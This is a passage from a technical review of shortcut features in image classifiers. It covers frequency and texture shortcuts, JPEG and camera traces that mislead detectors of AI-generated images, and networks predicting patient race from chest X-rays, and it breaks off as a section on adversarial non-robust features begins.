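To find a particular shortcut, one needs to know which frequencies a classifier uses for which class, not just that it uses fine detail. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, removed one frequency at a time from the pictures of a class and recorded how much the model's loss rose. (The loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability.) They then kept the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most. This method is slow, and would take an estimated 354 days on all of ImageNet. It can also miss frequencies that matter only in combination.

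Three of the same researchers later designed a faster search, which needs about nine days. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, work from coarse to fine:

1. Divide the grid of frequencies into large square patches, 56 by 56. Choose 60% of the patches at random, and repeat the draw to make 500 candidate sets.
2. For each set, remove all other frequencies from a sample of training pictures and measure the model's loss on each class.
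3. For each class, keep the sets with the lowest loss.
4. Divide the surviving sets into smaller patches, choose 60% of those, and test again. The patches shrink over six rounds to 2 by 2, and the last round tests 2,000 sets.
5. Filter the test pictures of each class with its best set, and record the true positive rate, the share of them that the model still labels correctly.

Since $0.6^6$ is about 0.047, each final set contains about 5% of the frequencies. This figure comes from the design of the search, so it isn't the minimum that a model needs. What the experiment does measure is how many classes a model can still recognise at that level. The table gives the number of ImageNet classes whose true positive rate on filtered pictures passed each threshold:

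| Model | Above 10% | Above 50% | Above 70% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 7 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 5 | 1 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 54 | 7 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 142 | 34 | 3 |

The two ResNets are convolutional networks (CNNs), which pass small filters over the picture. ViT-B is a transformer, and CCT is a transformer with some convolution built in. For between 22 and 142 of the 1,000 classes, the networks can classify most pictures correctly from a twentieth of the frequencies. These counts are probably too low, because Wang and colleagues limited the search to save time, and on CIFAR-10 a version of the search that used much less computation missed some of the strongest shortcuts.

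Most of the patterns the search found look like textures. Repeated runs on CIFAR-10 picked somewhat different frequencies each time, but the filtered pictures looked similar. Pictures of airplanes, for example, kept strip-like patterns, though the strips ran in different directions. The visible pattern is more stable than the list of frequencies, so the list is a poor way to identify the shortcut.

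Whether these shortcuts reduce accuracy depends on the test images. On newly collected photographs and photographs with added noise or blur, both of which largely keep their textures, the models were more accurate on classes with a frequency shortcut than on the rest. On cartoons, paintings and toys, which don't keep those textures, the models were less accurate on the shortcut classes. On black-and-white sketches, there was little difference. Someone who tested a model only on photographs would conclude that the shortcut was an advantage.

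Models also stayed more accurate on shortcut classes than on others under an adversarial attack. Wang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel in one step in the direction that raises the loss, here by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. CCT, the model with the most shortcuts, was the most robust. They suggest that such small changes hardly affect a texture.

The attack is weak and the shortcut classes were easier to begin with, so the result doesn't establish that the texture features are robust. But it is some evidence that a feature can be hard to see without being brittle.

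### Could it be a default guess?

"Window screen" was the only class above 90% for ResNet-18. The model recognised 66% of window screens in unfiltered pictures and 94% after the filter removed about 95% of the frequencies. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on the remaining frequencies and has learned little else about the class.

A simpler explanation is that a picture reduced to a few scattered frequencies tends to look like overlapping stripes, and so roughly like a mesh. The model might also classify a filtered picture of a dog as a window screen. The search could favor such frequencies because it scores each set on pictures of one class at a time. A set that made *every* picture look like a window screen would score very well on the window screen class.

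Checking this requires the false positive rate, which is the share of pictures from other classes that receive the same label after the same filtering. The 2025 search was evaluated only on true positives, but the 2023 study gives both rates for models trained on ten ImageNet classes. The last column below is calculated from those rates, assuming the classes are of equal size. Random guessing would give 10%.

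| Model and class | True positives | False positives | Share of these answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Siamese cat | 80% | 3.6% | 71% |
| ResNet-18, zebra | 80% | 11.8% | 43% |
| VGG-16 (an older CNN), container ship | 70% | 42.0% | 16% |
| ResNet-18 trained on pictures with replaced textures, Siamese cat | 98% | 54.7% | 17% |

The highest true positive rate in the table is among the least informative, because that model also labelled more than half of all the other filtered pictures "Siamese cat". The 2023 study counts a high false positive rate as further evidence of a shortcut, on the grounds that these frequencies push any picture towards the class. That may be true, but a model that defaulted to this label for strange pictures would produce the same numbers. In the first row, by contrast, the frequencies clearly distinguish cats from other things.

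Whether default guessing explains the result for window screens is still unclear. Default guessing can't be the whole explanation for the shortcut classes as a group, because it doesn't explain why these classes do better on noisy photographs and worse on cartoons even when the images are unfiltered.

A more direct test would remove the chosen 5% from otherwise complete pictures and compare the damage with that from removing a random 5% of similar strength. Keeping only a feature shows that it can be enough for the model, but showing that the model relies on it requires changing that feature while leaving the rest of the picture alone.

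"Shortcut" may also be the wrong word for these features. A window screen is more or less a mesh, and stripes are part of what people mean by "zebra". A model that uses these features is not using spurious ones, though it may use too few others. The network in the 2023 study confidently labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra, apparently because it made little use of the animal's shape.

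### Texture against shape

An older dispute concerns how much classifiers depend on texture in general. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so that one part looks much like another. By this definition, a picture crowded with bottles is a texture even though a single bottle isn't.

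"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture; increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness" (Geirhos et al., 2019) tested people and networks on 1,280 pictures in which texture and shape disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The pictures covered 16 categories and were made with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's and 22.1% of ResNet-50's matched the shape. For a ResNet-50 trained on a version of ImageNet in which random painting styles replaced the original textures, the figure was 81%, so the preference for texture wasn't a fixed property of the architecture.

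*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll et al., 2025) objects to this design on three grounds. First, style transfer copies colour and bits of local shape along with the texture. Second, it spreads the texture over the background, so the texture covers more of the image than the shape does. Third, people answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

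Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy survived. To disrupt shape they cut the picture into squares and shuffled them, with a 3-by-3 grid for global shape and a 6-by-6 grid for local shape. To reduce texture they used a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges. For colour they converted the picture to grey. Twenty people took the same test as the networks. The table shows accuracy as a share of what each achieved on the original pictures:

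| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Shuffling the squares reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy to 28% of normal. Each square keeps its texture when shuffled, so a model that relied on texture alone should have lost little accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape.

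The comparison between the columns is less fair than it looks. The researchers found that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture (52%), while the finer shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have reduced the network's accuracy by more than a fifth. Shuffling also creates new edges where the squares meet, which could lower a network's accuracy for reasons other than the loss of shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods leave traces of what they suppress and can add artefacts.

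The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues tested which cue a model follows when texture and shape conflict, while Burgert and colleagues tested how well a model performs when one of them is weak. A model could follow texture in the first test and still do reasonably well in the second. A small shape repeated often enough also becomes a texture, so "local shape" in one paper may overlap with "texture" in the other.

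A third design shows each cue by itself. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, made separate pictures of pure shape and pure texture, and recorded how high a model ranked the correct label among all its possible labels. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means that only texture matters, ResNet-50 scored 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older conflict pictures. They also found that people often disagreed about what the textures in the older pictures were. Agreement was 0.29 for those textures and 0.80 for the new ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

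Poor agreement is a good reason to distrust the older pictures as a measure of preference. The new pictures, however, use ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as clocks, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries. The score of 0.49 therefore means that ResNet-50 handles clear shapes and clear textures about equally well, but it doesn't show whether the model would use shape or texture to recognise a cat.

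On balance, the evidence no longer supports the idea that CNNs trained on ImageNet run mostly on texture, but the basic ResNet-50 does use it more than people do. The last row of Burgert and colleagues' results also matters for language-based audits. CLIP kept 95% of its accuracy with reduced texture, against 80% for the basic ResNet-50, so an audit that matches words to pictures with CLIP may be checking a classifier with a model that depends less on texture than the classifier does. (CLIP's embeddings may still contain the texture, as they do compression.)

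### When the subject is texture

Which features a model relies on also depends on the kind of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on aerial and satellite photographs, reducing texture hurt performance much more than it did with everyday objects. Models for medical images were more sensitive to the loss of colour, though this varied between datasets.

Networks can learn coarse shortcuts even from pictures whose useful information is mostly in fine detail. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied datasets that include microscope slides, textiles, terrain and AI-generated pictures. They split each picture into frequencies with a relative of the Fourier transform that uses only cosines, then removed one group of frequencies at a time from the test pictures. Most of the networks' accuracy came from a few of the lowest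 frequencies.

They then removed the lowest frequencies from both the training and test pictures and trained new networks. Accuracy rose by up to 10%, though by only 0.6% on CIFAR-10. The original networks had evidently relied on coarse patterns when better evidence was available. This also made them fragile. Simulated fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, reduced accuracy by as much as 70%, and removing those frequencies recovered up to 40%. Some large pretrained models can have the same weakness, including general ones such as CLIP and others built for microscope slides.

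Şirin and colleagues attribute the low-frequency patterns to the background, such as shading or camera effects. If they are right, these patterns are better examples of spurious features than a zebra's stripes, since the shading on a piece of cloth has nothing to do with how it was woven. But frequency analysis alone can't distinguish a shadow from a naturally dark area of tissue. The improvement in accuracy doesn't prove them right either, because removing strong, gradual changes in brightness might make the fine detail easier to learn.

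### What has a name

People have been collecting words for textures for decades. One early list, described in the survey *From BoW to CNN* (2018), has six properties: coarseness, contrast, directionality, line-likeness, regularity and roughness. *Describing Textures in the Wild* (2013) introduced the Describable Textures Dataset, which labels 5,640 pictures from the web with 47 English adjectives, such as "dotted", "chequered" and "honeycombed". For *A Procedural Texture Generation Framework Based on Semantic Descriptions* (2017), 20 people described 450 computer-generated textures and repeatedly merged similar groups, which produced 43 attributes.

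These vocabularies make many frequency shortcuts describable, though the cases differ:

- **Zebra.** "Black and white stripes" is short, and a reader can use it to predict the mistake with the zebra-patterned clothes. A captioner might well mention the pattern on the clothes, so even Bias-to-Text could find this shortcut if the test set contained enough such pictures.
- **Window screen.** "A fine mesh" is probably an adequate description, if the shortcut is real. But a caption that already says "a window screen" has little reason to mention the mesh, so the texture stays hidden behind the name of the object.
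- **Container ship.** The 2023 study treats this shortcut as a texture without giving it a name. With VGG-16's false positive rate of 42%, it is unclear how specific the pattern is, and a name would be premature.
- **Uneven shading.** "Darker towards the left" is easy to say and to measure. Captioners presumably mention lighting only when it is striking.

A feature defined by a range of frequencies can have a short description even if a person would not notice it. For example, "more strength than usual above 60 cycles per picture width" is short and a program can check it, so the feature counts as describable, just as "saved at JPEG quality 75" does.

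The most obvious differences without names are those between textures that share a name. *From BoW to CNN* points out that several visibly different textures might all count as "braided". Suppose one factory's cloth in a dataset is always slightly coarser than another's. Calling both "woven" is accurate but doesn't help someone who wants to know which cloth the classifier associates with which label.

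Longer descriptions can help. Wu, Timm and Maji (2020), in *Describing Textures using Natural Language*, collected 24,697 descriptions of pictures from the Describable Textures Dataset. The descriptions contained 22,435 phrases, but only 655 were common enough to use in the evaluation. People evidently go well beyond a fixed list by combining words for colour, material and pattern. The models they tested handled these combinations badly, often failing to connect a colour with the dots rather than the background.

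In the same paper, Wu and colleagues tried to describe in words the textures used by texture-based classifiers of birds, flowers and butterflies. For each class, they generated pictures that the classifier would score highly, then captioned them with a model trained on the paper's texture descriptions. The caption for the tiger lily was "black, red, white, and dotted", which describes the flower fairly well. A captioner trained on descriptions of textures can therefore report details that an ordinary one, trained mostly on descriptions of objects, would leave out. But this test used features that people already know about, so it doesn't show that the method would find an unexpected one.

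More recent models also have trouble with textures that don't suggest an object or a material. Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked models to find which of three pictures had the same texture as a fourth. The leading models of the time did almost as well as people when the pictures showed materials in realistic three-dimensional scenes, but much worse than people on flat, abstract textures. Small networks trained for the task did well, so the pictures contained enough information to match the textures.

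Eppel and colleagues also ran a text-only version of the test with shapes. One model described each shape separately, and a second model had to find the match from the descriptions alone. For rotated shapes in plain colours, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 90% from the pictures and 84% from the descriptions. When random textures filled the shapes and backgrounds, it scored 58% from the pictures and 68% from the descriptions. So even odd outlines with no name can be described well enough to distinguish them from two random alternatives. The same test using textures from a single family, such as three kinds of braid, would come close to measuring what texture words leave out.

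Some frequency patterns may have no good description in words. A filter that keeps about 5% of the frequencies in a 224-by-224 picture keeps roughly 2,500 numbers for each colour channel. If those numbers form a mesh, the word "mesh" can replace most of them. If they form a faint irregular pattern, a program can still measure it from the full list, but that list is far too long to count as a description. The nearly invisible remains that gave models more than 50% accuracy on ImageNet pose a similar problem, because "faint outlines and grain" describes all of them and doesn't distinguish one class from another.

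## Traces of compression, cameras and scanners

JPEG compression also alters the frequencies in a picture, but it follows a published procedure, so an engineer can state exactly what it does to a file.

### How JPEG leaves a trace

A JPEG program first separates a picture's brightness from its colour, and often stores the colour at a lower resolution because people see fine detail mainly in brightness. It then divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. Each block is a sum of 64 striped patterns, like those in the Fourier transform but made only of cosines. The program calculates the strength $F(u,v)$ of each pattern.

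Most of the loss comes from the next step, which is rounding. The program divides each strength by a whole number $q(u,v)$ from a table and keeps only the nearest integer. To display the picture, other software multiplies that integer by $q(u,v)$ again, so the strength becomes

$$\hat{F}(u,v) = q(u,v) \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{F(u,v)}{q(u,v)}\right).$$

The quality setting determines how large the divisors are. In a widely used table for brightness, the divisor for the finest pattern is 10 at quality 95 and 50 at quality 75. Suppose this pattern has a strength of 20 in some block. At quality 95 it is kept unchanged, because 20/10 is exactly 2. At quality 75, 20/50 is 0.4, which rounds to zero, so the pattern disappears from the block.

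People rarely notice these rounding errors because the largest divisors are mostly for fine patterns, where errors are hardest to see. But the errors are very regular. All the blocks share one table, so the strengths throughout the picture are multiples of the same few numbers. The program also rounds each block separately, which leaves faint steps in brightness every eight pixels. Even a 450-by-450-pixel picture has more than 3,000 blocks, and a network can combine weak evidence from all of them.

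### Detectors of AI-generated images

GenImage is a large collection of photographs and AI-generated images for training detectors, which are classifiers that tell the two apart. The photographs come from ImageNet and are JPEG files, mostly saved at quality 96. The generated images come from eight image generators and are saved as PNG, a format that discards no image data. A detector could therefore do well just by detecting signs of JPEG compression.

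In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) tested whether detectors do this. They trained each ResNet-50 detector on photographs and the output of one generator, then compressed the test images at lower and lower quality. Averaged over all pairings of training and test generators, accuracy was 53.9% at quality 95 and 50.6% at quality 80, compared with about 50% for guessing. In nearly all their mistakes, the detectors labelled compressed AI-generated images as photographs.

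The detectors might have relied on the right feature and still failed. Generators leave their own faint marks in images, and compression removes faint detail, so it may have removed the marks the detectors were using.

The second experiment used only photographs. Grommelt and colleagues took uncompressed pictures of faces from another collection, FFHQ, and gave them to the detector trained on images from Midjourney, one of the eight generators. They then compressed the same pictures and tested again:

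| Compression | None | Quality 95 | Quality 90 | Quality 80 | Quality 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled as photographs | 80.5% | 94.8% | 98.9% | 99.95% | 100% |

Compressing real photographs at quality 95, a setting at which most people would see no change, cut the share that the detector mistook for AI-generated images from about 20% to 5%. Real photographs have no generator's marks to destroy, so compression must also affect the detector in some other way.

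This experiment used one detector and one kind of photograph. It also doesn't show what the detector responds to, which could be the blocks or just the loss of fine grain. Grommelt and colleagues suggest that generators trained on JPEG files produce images with something like compression damage in them, so the detectors may be distinguishing real damage from an imitation.

Next they retrained the detectors on photographs and generated images that all had quality 96. Average accuracy on test images at quality 95 rose from 53.9% to 67.2%, but at quality 60 it rose only from 50.6% to 55.1%. The innocent explanation is therefore probably right in part, since the detectors still did poorly on heavily compressed images even when they could not have learned this shortcut. Compressing training images at random, a common precaution, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the photographs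 are then compressed twice and the generated images only once, and a detector can learn that difference.

The images also differed in size. BigGAN produces only images of 128 by 128 pixels, while most of the photographs are around 450 by 450. The detectors resize everything to 224 by 224, so they enlarge BigGAN's images and shrink most of the photographs, and each operation leaves its own traces. Differences in resolution can also help a model recognise which dataset a picture came from. Detectors tended to make more mistakes on photographs that were close in size to their generator's images. For the three generators that produce images of 512 by 512 pixels, Grommelt and colleagues matched size and compression in the training data. Average accuracy across all the generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, although the detectors had less than a quarter as many training images.

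Some newer detectors involve no training on labelled real and generated images, so they can't learn the JPEG shortcut this way. One type uses an autoencoder, a network that squeezes an image into a short code and rebuilds it, and measures how closely the rebuilt image matches the original. Generated images tend to match better. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, found that the file formats in GenImage can still distort the evaluation of these detectors. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a detector ranks a random generated image as more suspicious than a random photograph. Guessing gives 0.5. The figures below are for one version of the autoencoder method:

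| Test images | No further compression | Quality 70 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As supplied in GenImage | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.762 |
| All saved at quality 95 first | 0.749 | 0.753 | 0.760 |

In the first row, compression seems to make generated images easier to detect. Zhou and Wang attribute this to the photographs having already been JPEG-compressed, so that further compression changed them less than it changed the generated images. Giving all the images the same compression history halved the rise in detectability, and what remained came almost entirely from BigGAN images.

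These differences are small for a test with 1,500 images, and without further compression, the change of format moved the scores by at most 0.01 for every method tested. Resizing had a much larger effect. With another version of the autoencoder method, the AUC for BigGAN images was 0.911 after scaling the images to 512 pixels and 0.528 at their original size.

### What general-purpose encoders retain

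Learning about compression helps a detector separate its two classes. Ramos and colleagues found similar traces in encoders that were not trained as detectors. The six compression levels in their test combined quality settings of 75, 85 and 95 with two ways of storing colour, so they include the two settings in the ants and bees example.

Ramos and colleagues tested 47 encoders of three types:

- 24 contrastive vision-language encoders, such as CLIP and SigLIP
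- 11 supervised encoders, which learn from ImageNet's labels
- 12 self-supervised encoders, which learn from pictures alone, partly by matching altered copies of the same picture

They left each encoder unchanged and trained a linear probe on its embeddings. A linear probe is a classifier that only computes weighted sums, so it can do little more than read out what the embedding already contains. Besides compression, the probes had to identify three levels of sharpening and three levels of resizing. With some vision-language encoders, they were more than 80% accurate on both, as they were on compression. The hardest task was telling which of four formulas had computed the new pixels during resizing, but probes on the best encoders still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. Self-supervised encoders generally did worst.

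Cameras are harder to study because people use different cameras for different subjects. A probe might recognise a long lens because there is a bird in the picture. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr along with their Exif data, which records the camera and settings used for each picture. They covered the middle 95% of each picture, leaving only a thin border, which made ordinary ImageNet classification fail. They also made sure that no photographer had pictures in both the training and test sets.

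With all but the border of each image masked, probes on every vision-language encoder identified the camera manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some exceeded 30%. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. The signal is weak, but it comes from a twentieth of the picture. The border can still show sky or grass, so the mask may not hide the subject completely. Accuracy was higher without the mask, perhaps because the probes could then also use the subject to infer the manufacturer.

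An encoder might record these traces without their affecting its usual work. To check, Ramos and colleagues classified each test picture by a vote among the training pictures with the most similar embeddings, ten of them on ImageNet. They varied how the processing of the training pictures compared with that of the test picture:

| Arrangement | Training pictures of the correct class | Training pictures of other classes | Effect on accuracy |
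|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Same processing | Same processing | None |
| Aligned | Same processing | Different processing | Higher, for sensitive encoders |
| In conflict | Different processing | Same processing | Lower, for sensitive encoders |
| All different | Different processing | Different processing | Usually slightly lower |

JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. Vision-language encoders were again the most sensitive, and self-supervised ones the least.

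The last row of the table corresponds to the usual test of robustness, in which a model is tested on processing that was absent from its training pictures. Mild compression did almost no harm in that test, and mixing the processing at random among the training pictures also did little. The large effects appeared only when processing was linked to the label, as it is when compression is a spurious feature. Ramos and colleagues made the link complete by preparing a separate training set for every test picture, which is highly artificial. However, GenImage comes close to such a link, because its photographs are in one format and its generated images in another.

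For cameras, they took 730 pairs of photographs themselves, each showing the same scene from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to pick out its partner from photographs of other scenes. Every encoder did worse when those other photographs came from the same type of camera as the given one. Some that were otherwise almost perfect fell below 85%, because a different scene from a similar camera seemed closer than the same scene from a different camera. Phones and older cameras can differ visibly in colour and sharpness, so the drop may not be caused by traces that people can't see.

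Vision-language encoders may carry these traces most strongly because their training makes few random changes to the images. Self-supervised training usually alters the colours of pictures and blurs them at random, and rewards the encoder for ignoring the changes, but CLIP's training includes little of this. When Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style encoder with such alterations, the traces of processing and their effect on classification became much weaker. The traces of cameras weakened less consistently. This explanation is incomplete, though, because SigLIP carries weaker traces of compression than other vision-language encoders, even though its training doesn't include heavy alterations either.

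Differences in compression could also mislead language-based audits that use CLIP to compare images with words. If two sets of images differ in compression, their average similarity to an unrelated word might also differ, and the audit could then report that word as the shortcut.

### Scanners and X-rays

Hospitals differ in their scanners and settings, and in how ill their patients are. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, an article on bias in medical AI, describes models that predicted pneumonia by learning where a chest X-ray came from. COVID-19 models have done the same. Such a model can look accurate when tested on images from the same hospitals but fail elsewhere.

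Neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally believe they can't do themselves. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to make this prediction. On chest X-rays from datasets that the networks had not trained on, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99.

This matters because a diagnostic model might use race as a shortcut and too readily classify patients from some groups as healthy. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* calls this error underdiagnosis and points out that it leaves patients without treatment when they most need it.

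Gichoya and colleagues tried to find where in the X-rays the information was. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave only 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density left the AUC at about 0.95. A single ninth of the picture usually worked almost as well as the whole.

They also filtered the X-rays by frequency and trained networks on what was left. Networks did well with only the low frequencies, which left the pictures badly blurred, and with only the high frequencies, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. So the information seems to be spread across many frequencies and many places, and removing any one of them leaves plenty in the others. The researchers could not isolate a specific feature that explained the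 networks' performance.

### How much do acquisition settings explain?

One possible explanation is that hospitals image different groups of patients differently. Gichoya and colleagues tested this by training networks on X-rays from a single type of equipment and from a single hospital location, but the networks still predicted race well.

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) controlled the settings more closely in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, using X-rays from one scanner model and restricting the tube voltage and exposure. A network given the whole image scored 0.99, the same as without these controls.

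Burns and colleagues also reduced each X-ray to a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey, which removes all shapes. Using only these counts, their best model distinguished Black patients from everyone else with an AUC of 0.77. The X-rays came from several hospitals whose patients and image files differed, so the model may partly have recognised the hospital. Another model that used only counts scored 0.75 on X-rays from a single institution and scanner model, taken at a fixed tube voltage. When they fixed the exposure as well, the score fell to 0.40, which is worse than guessing and suggests that such models are rather unstable.

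The direction of the beam is another candidate. *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* (2022) explains that the preferred chest X-ray is of a standing patient, with the beam passing from back to front. If the beam passes from front to back, the heart looks larger than it is, and the patient is probably more seriously ill. In one large collection, tabulated in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), 75.9% of White patients' X-rays and 68.9% of Black patients' X-rays were taken from front to back. At these rates, a model given only the direction would tell the two groups apart with an AUC of about 0.54.

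However, Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite a 2024 finding by William Lotter that technical factors such as beam direction contribute substantially to how well models detect race. The findings may be compatible, because beam direction could shift a network's predictions considerably without supplying most of the information. On the present evidence, acquisition settings probably explain some of the models' ability to predict race, but the tests with fixed equipment make it hard to argue that they explain most of it.

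Sutariya and Petersen measured how much information about race a model contains after training only to diagnose disease. They trained a DenseNet-121 network on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays. They then froze its encoder and trained a small classifier to predict race from the encoder's output, which gave an AUC of 0.64. Gichoya and colleagues had trained the same type of network on the same collection specifically to predict race, and it reached an AUC of 0.94. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that a diagnostic model keeps only a modest part of the available information about race.

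They also tried removing parts of the picture that have little to do with the lungs. One method blacked out everything outside the lungs and a margin around them, and another cropped the picture to a box containing them. The table shows the AUC on MIMIC-CXR and on CheXpert, a collection from elsewhere:

| Preparation | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Race, CheXpert | Diagnosis, MIMIC-CXR | Diagnosis, CheXpert |
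|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Blacking out | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |

Cropping made race a little harder to predict on CheXpert and hardly affected diagnosis. On MIMIC-CXR, it made no difference to how well race could be predicted. The gap in diagnostic performance between racial groups narrowed from 0.078 to 0.068 on CheXpert but widened slightly on MIMIC-CXR, from 0.033 to 0.035. Cropping looks like an easy precaution with a small and uncertain benefit. Sutariya and Petersen point out that a model that contains information about race need not use it for diagnosis. They cite earlier work in which differences in underdiagnosis between groups tended to disappear after researchers accounted for age, sex and how common each disease was.

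### A language-based audit of a race classifier

In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language-based audit to investigate what a race classifier relies on. RadDiff compares two sets of X-rays. A model trained on medical images writes a report on each X-ray, and a language model uses samples of the reports, along with the X-rays, to propose differences between the sets. A CLIP-style medical model then ranks the proposals by how much better they fit one set than the other, and the best ones go back to the language model for another round. On a benchmark of 57 pairs of sets with known differences, RadDiff's top answer scored 47%, compared with 2% for a general-purpose predecessor.

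The researchers trained a classifier that predicted race with about 75% accuracy, and collected X-rays that it labelled as White or Asian with more than 95% confidence. For the White set, RadDiff listed implanted drug ports that ended at a particular vein junction, and breathing tubes about 3.5 cm above the point where the windpipe divides. For the Asian set, seven of the top ten differences amounted to the X-ray looking normal.

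None of the reported differences involves exposure, tube voltage, scanner model or image processing. Shen and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies mostly on "non-biological confounders", including differences in acquisition. The audit doesn't establish this, though it may be right, because RadDiff, like Bias-to-Text, doesn't change any pictures. A difference in breathing tubes could appear on the list even if the classifier ignored tubes. The devices also can't easily explain why the networks in Gichoya and colleagues' earlier work did almost as well with a ninth of the picture.

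RadDiff was unlikely to find a trace of the scanner, because its stated task is to find anatomical and pathological differences and its captioner learned from radiologists' reports, which are mostly about the patient. The benchmark includes at least one difference in how the images were taken (a single view versus front and side views), but radiologists routinely write down which views they have.

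### Exact names that captions leave out

Acquisition settings such as "ISO 800" and "front-to-back projection" are as easy to describe as JPEG quality, and ordinary captions omit them for the same reasons. But the file often records them. Photographs have Exif data, and hospital X-rays have a similar header that lists the scanner, voltage and exposure. A researcher can compare these entries with the labels before training a model. Counting the file formats in each class of GenImage would have been enough to reveal a possible problem.

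However, a file's header doesn't always show that the image was once a JPEG. Grommelt and colleagues list six datasets for detecting generated images, and in all six, most of the photographs had been compressed as JPEGs while the generated images were PNG files. In one of the six, the photographs had later been saved as PNGs too, so counting formats would find no difference, though the rounding from JPEG compression is still in the pixels. To find it, a program would have to check whether the strengths in each block cluster around multiples of the same numbers.

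The name of a camera or file setting can be a good description of a shortcut even if nobody knows exactly which pixels the model responds to. Someone who reads "this detector treats JPEG compression as a sign of a real photograph" can predict that saving a generated image as a JPEG will often fool it, and test that in a minute.

No comparable sentence describes how networks predict race, but *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* gives partial descriptions. Experts compared X-rays in which a feature linked to the prediction was stronger or weaker, and described the differences. As the predicted probability that the patient was Black increased, the bones stood out more, the collarbones were lower relative to the tops of the lungs, and the upper lungs took up less space. The position of the collarbones also depends on posture and the angle of the beam, so that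 feature could be a trace of how the X-ray was taken. Networks could still predict race after researchers had clipped the brightest pixels or cut away most of the picture, so these three descriptions probably cover only part of what the networks can use.

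## The experiment on non-robust features

Networks can predict race from an X-ray using information that experts have only partly described. Ordinary photographs may contain such information too, and the best-known evidence comes from research on adversarial perturbations. A person sees no difference between a photograph of a dog and a slightly perturbed copy, but a network may confidently label the copy "frog".

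Researchers had mostly regarded these errors as flaws in the networks, perhaps caused by overfitting or by the large number of pixels in an image. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed instead that the perturbations alter features that predict the label in ordinary photographs. Training would then lead a network to rely on these features whether or not people can see them.

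### Usefulness and robust usefulness

The definitions in the paper are for two classes, with a label $y$ that is either +1 or −1. Ilyas and colleagues rescale each feature $f(x)$ of a picture $x$ so that its mean over the whole dataset is 0 and its variance is 1. Its usefulness is its expected correlation with the label:

$$\rho(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big]$$

This is positive if the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other, and it can't exceed 1. (If it comes out negative, reversing the sign of $f$ makes it positive.)

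Robust usefulness is the same average after an adversary has made the worst allowed change to every picture:

$$\gamma(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and "inf" selects the most damaging one. A robust feature is still positively correlated with the label under that perturbation. A useful non-robust feature has usefulness clearly above zero but robust usefulness below zero, so the adversary can make it point to the wrong class.

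For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues allowed perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the largest allowed perturbation, if spread evenly, changes each value by about 2 of 255 brightness levels.

### A hundred weak measurements

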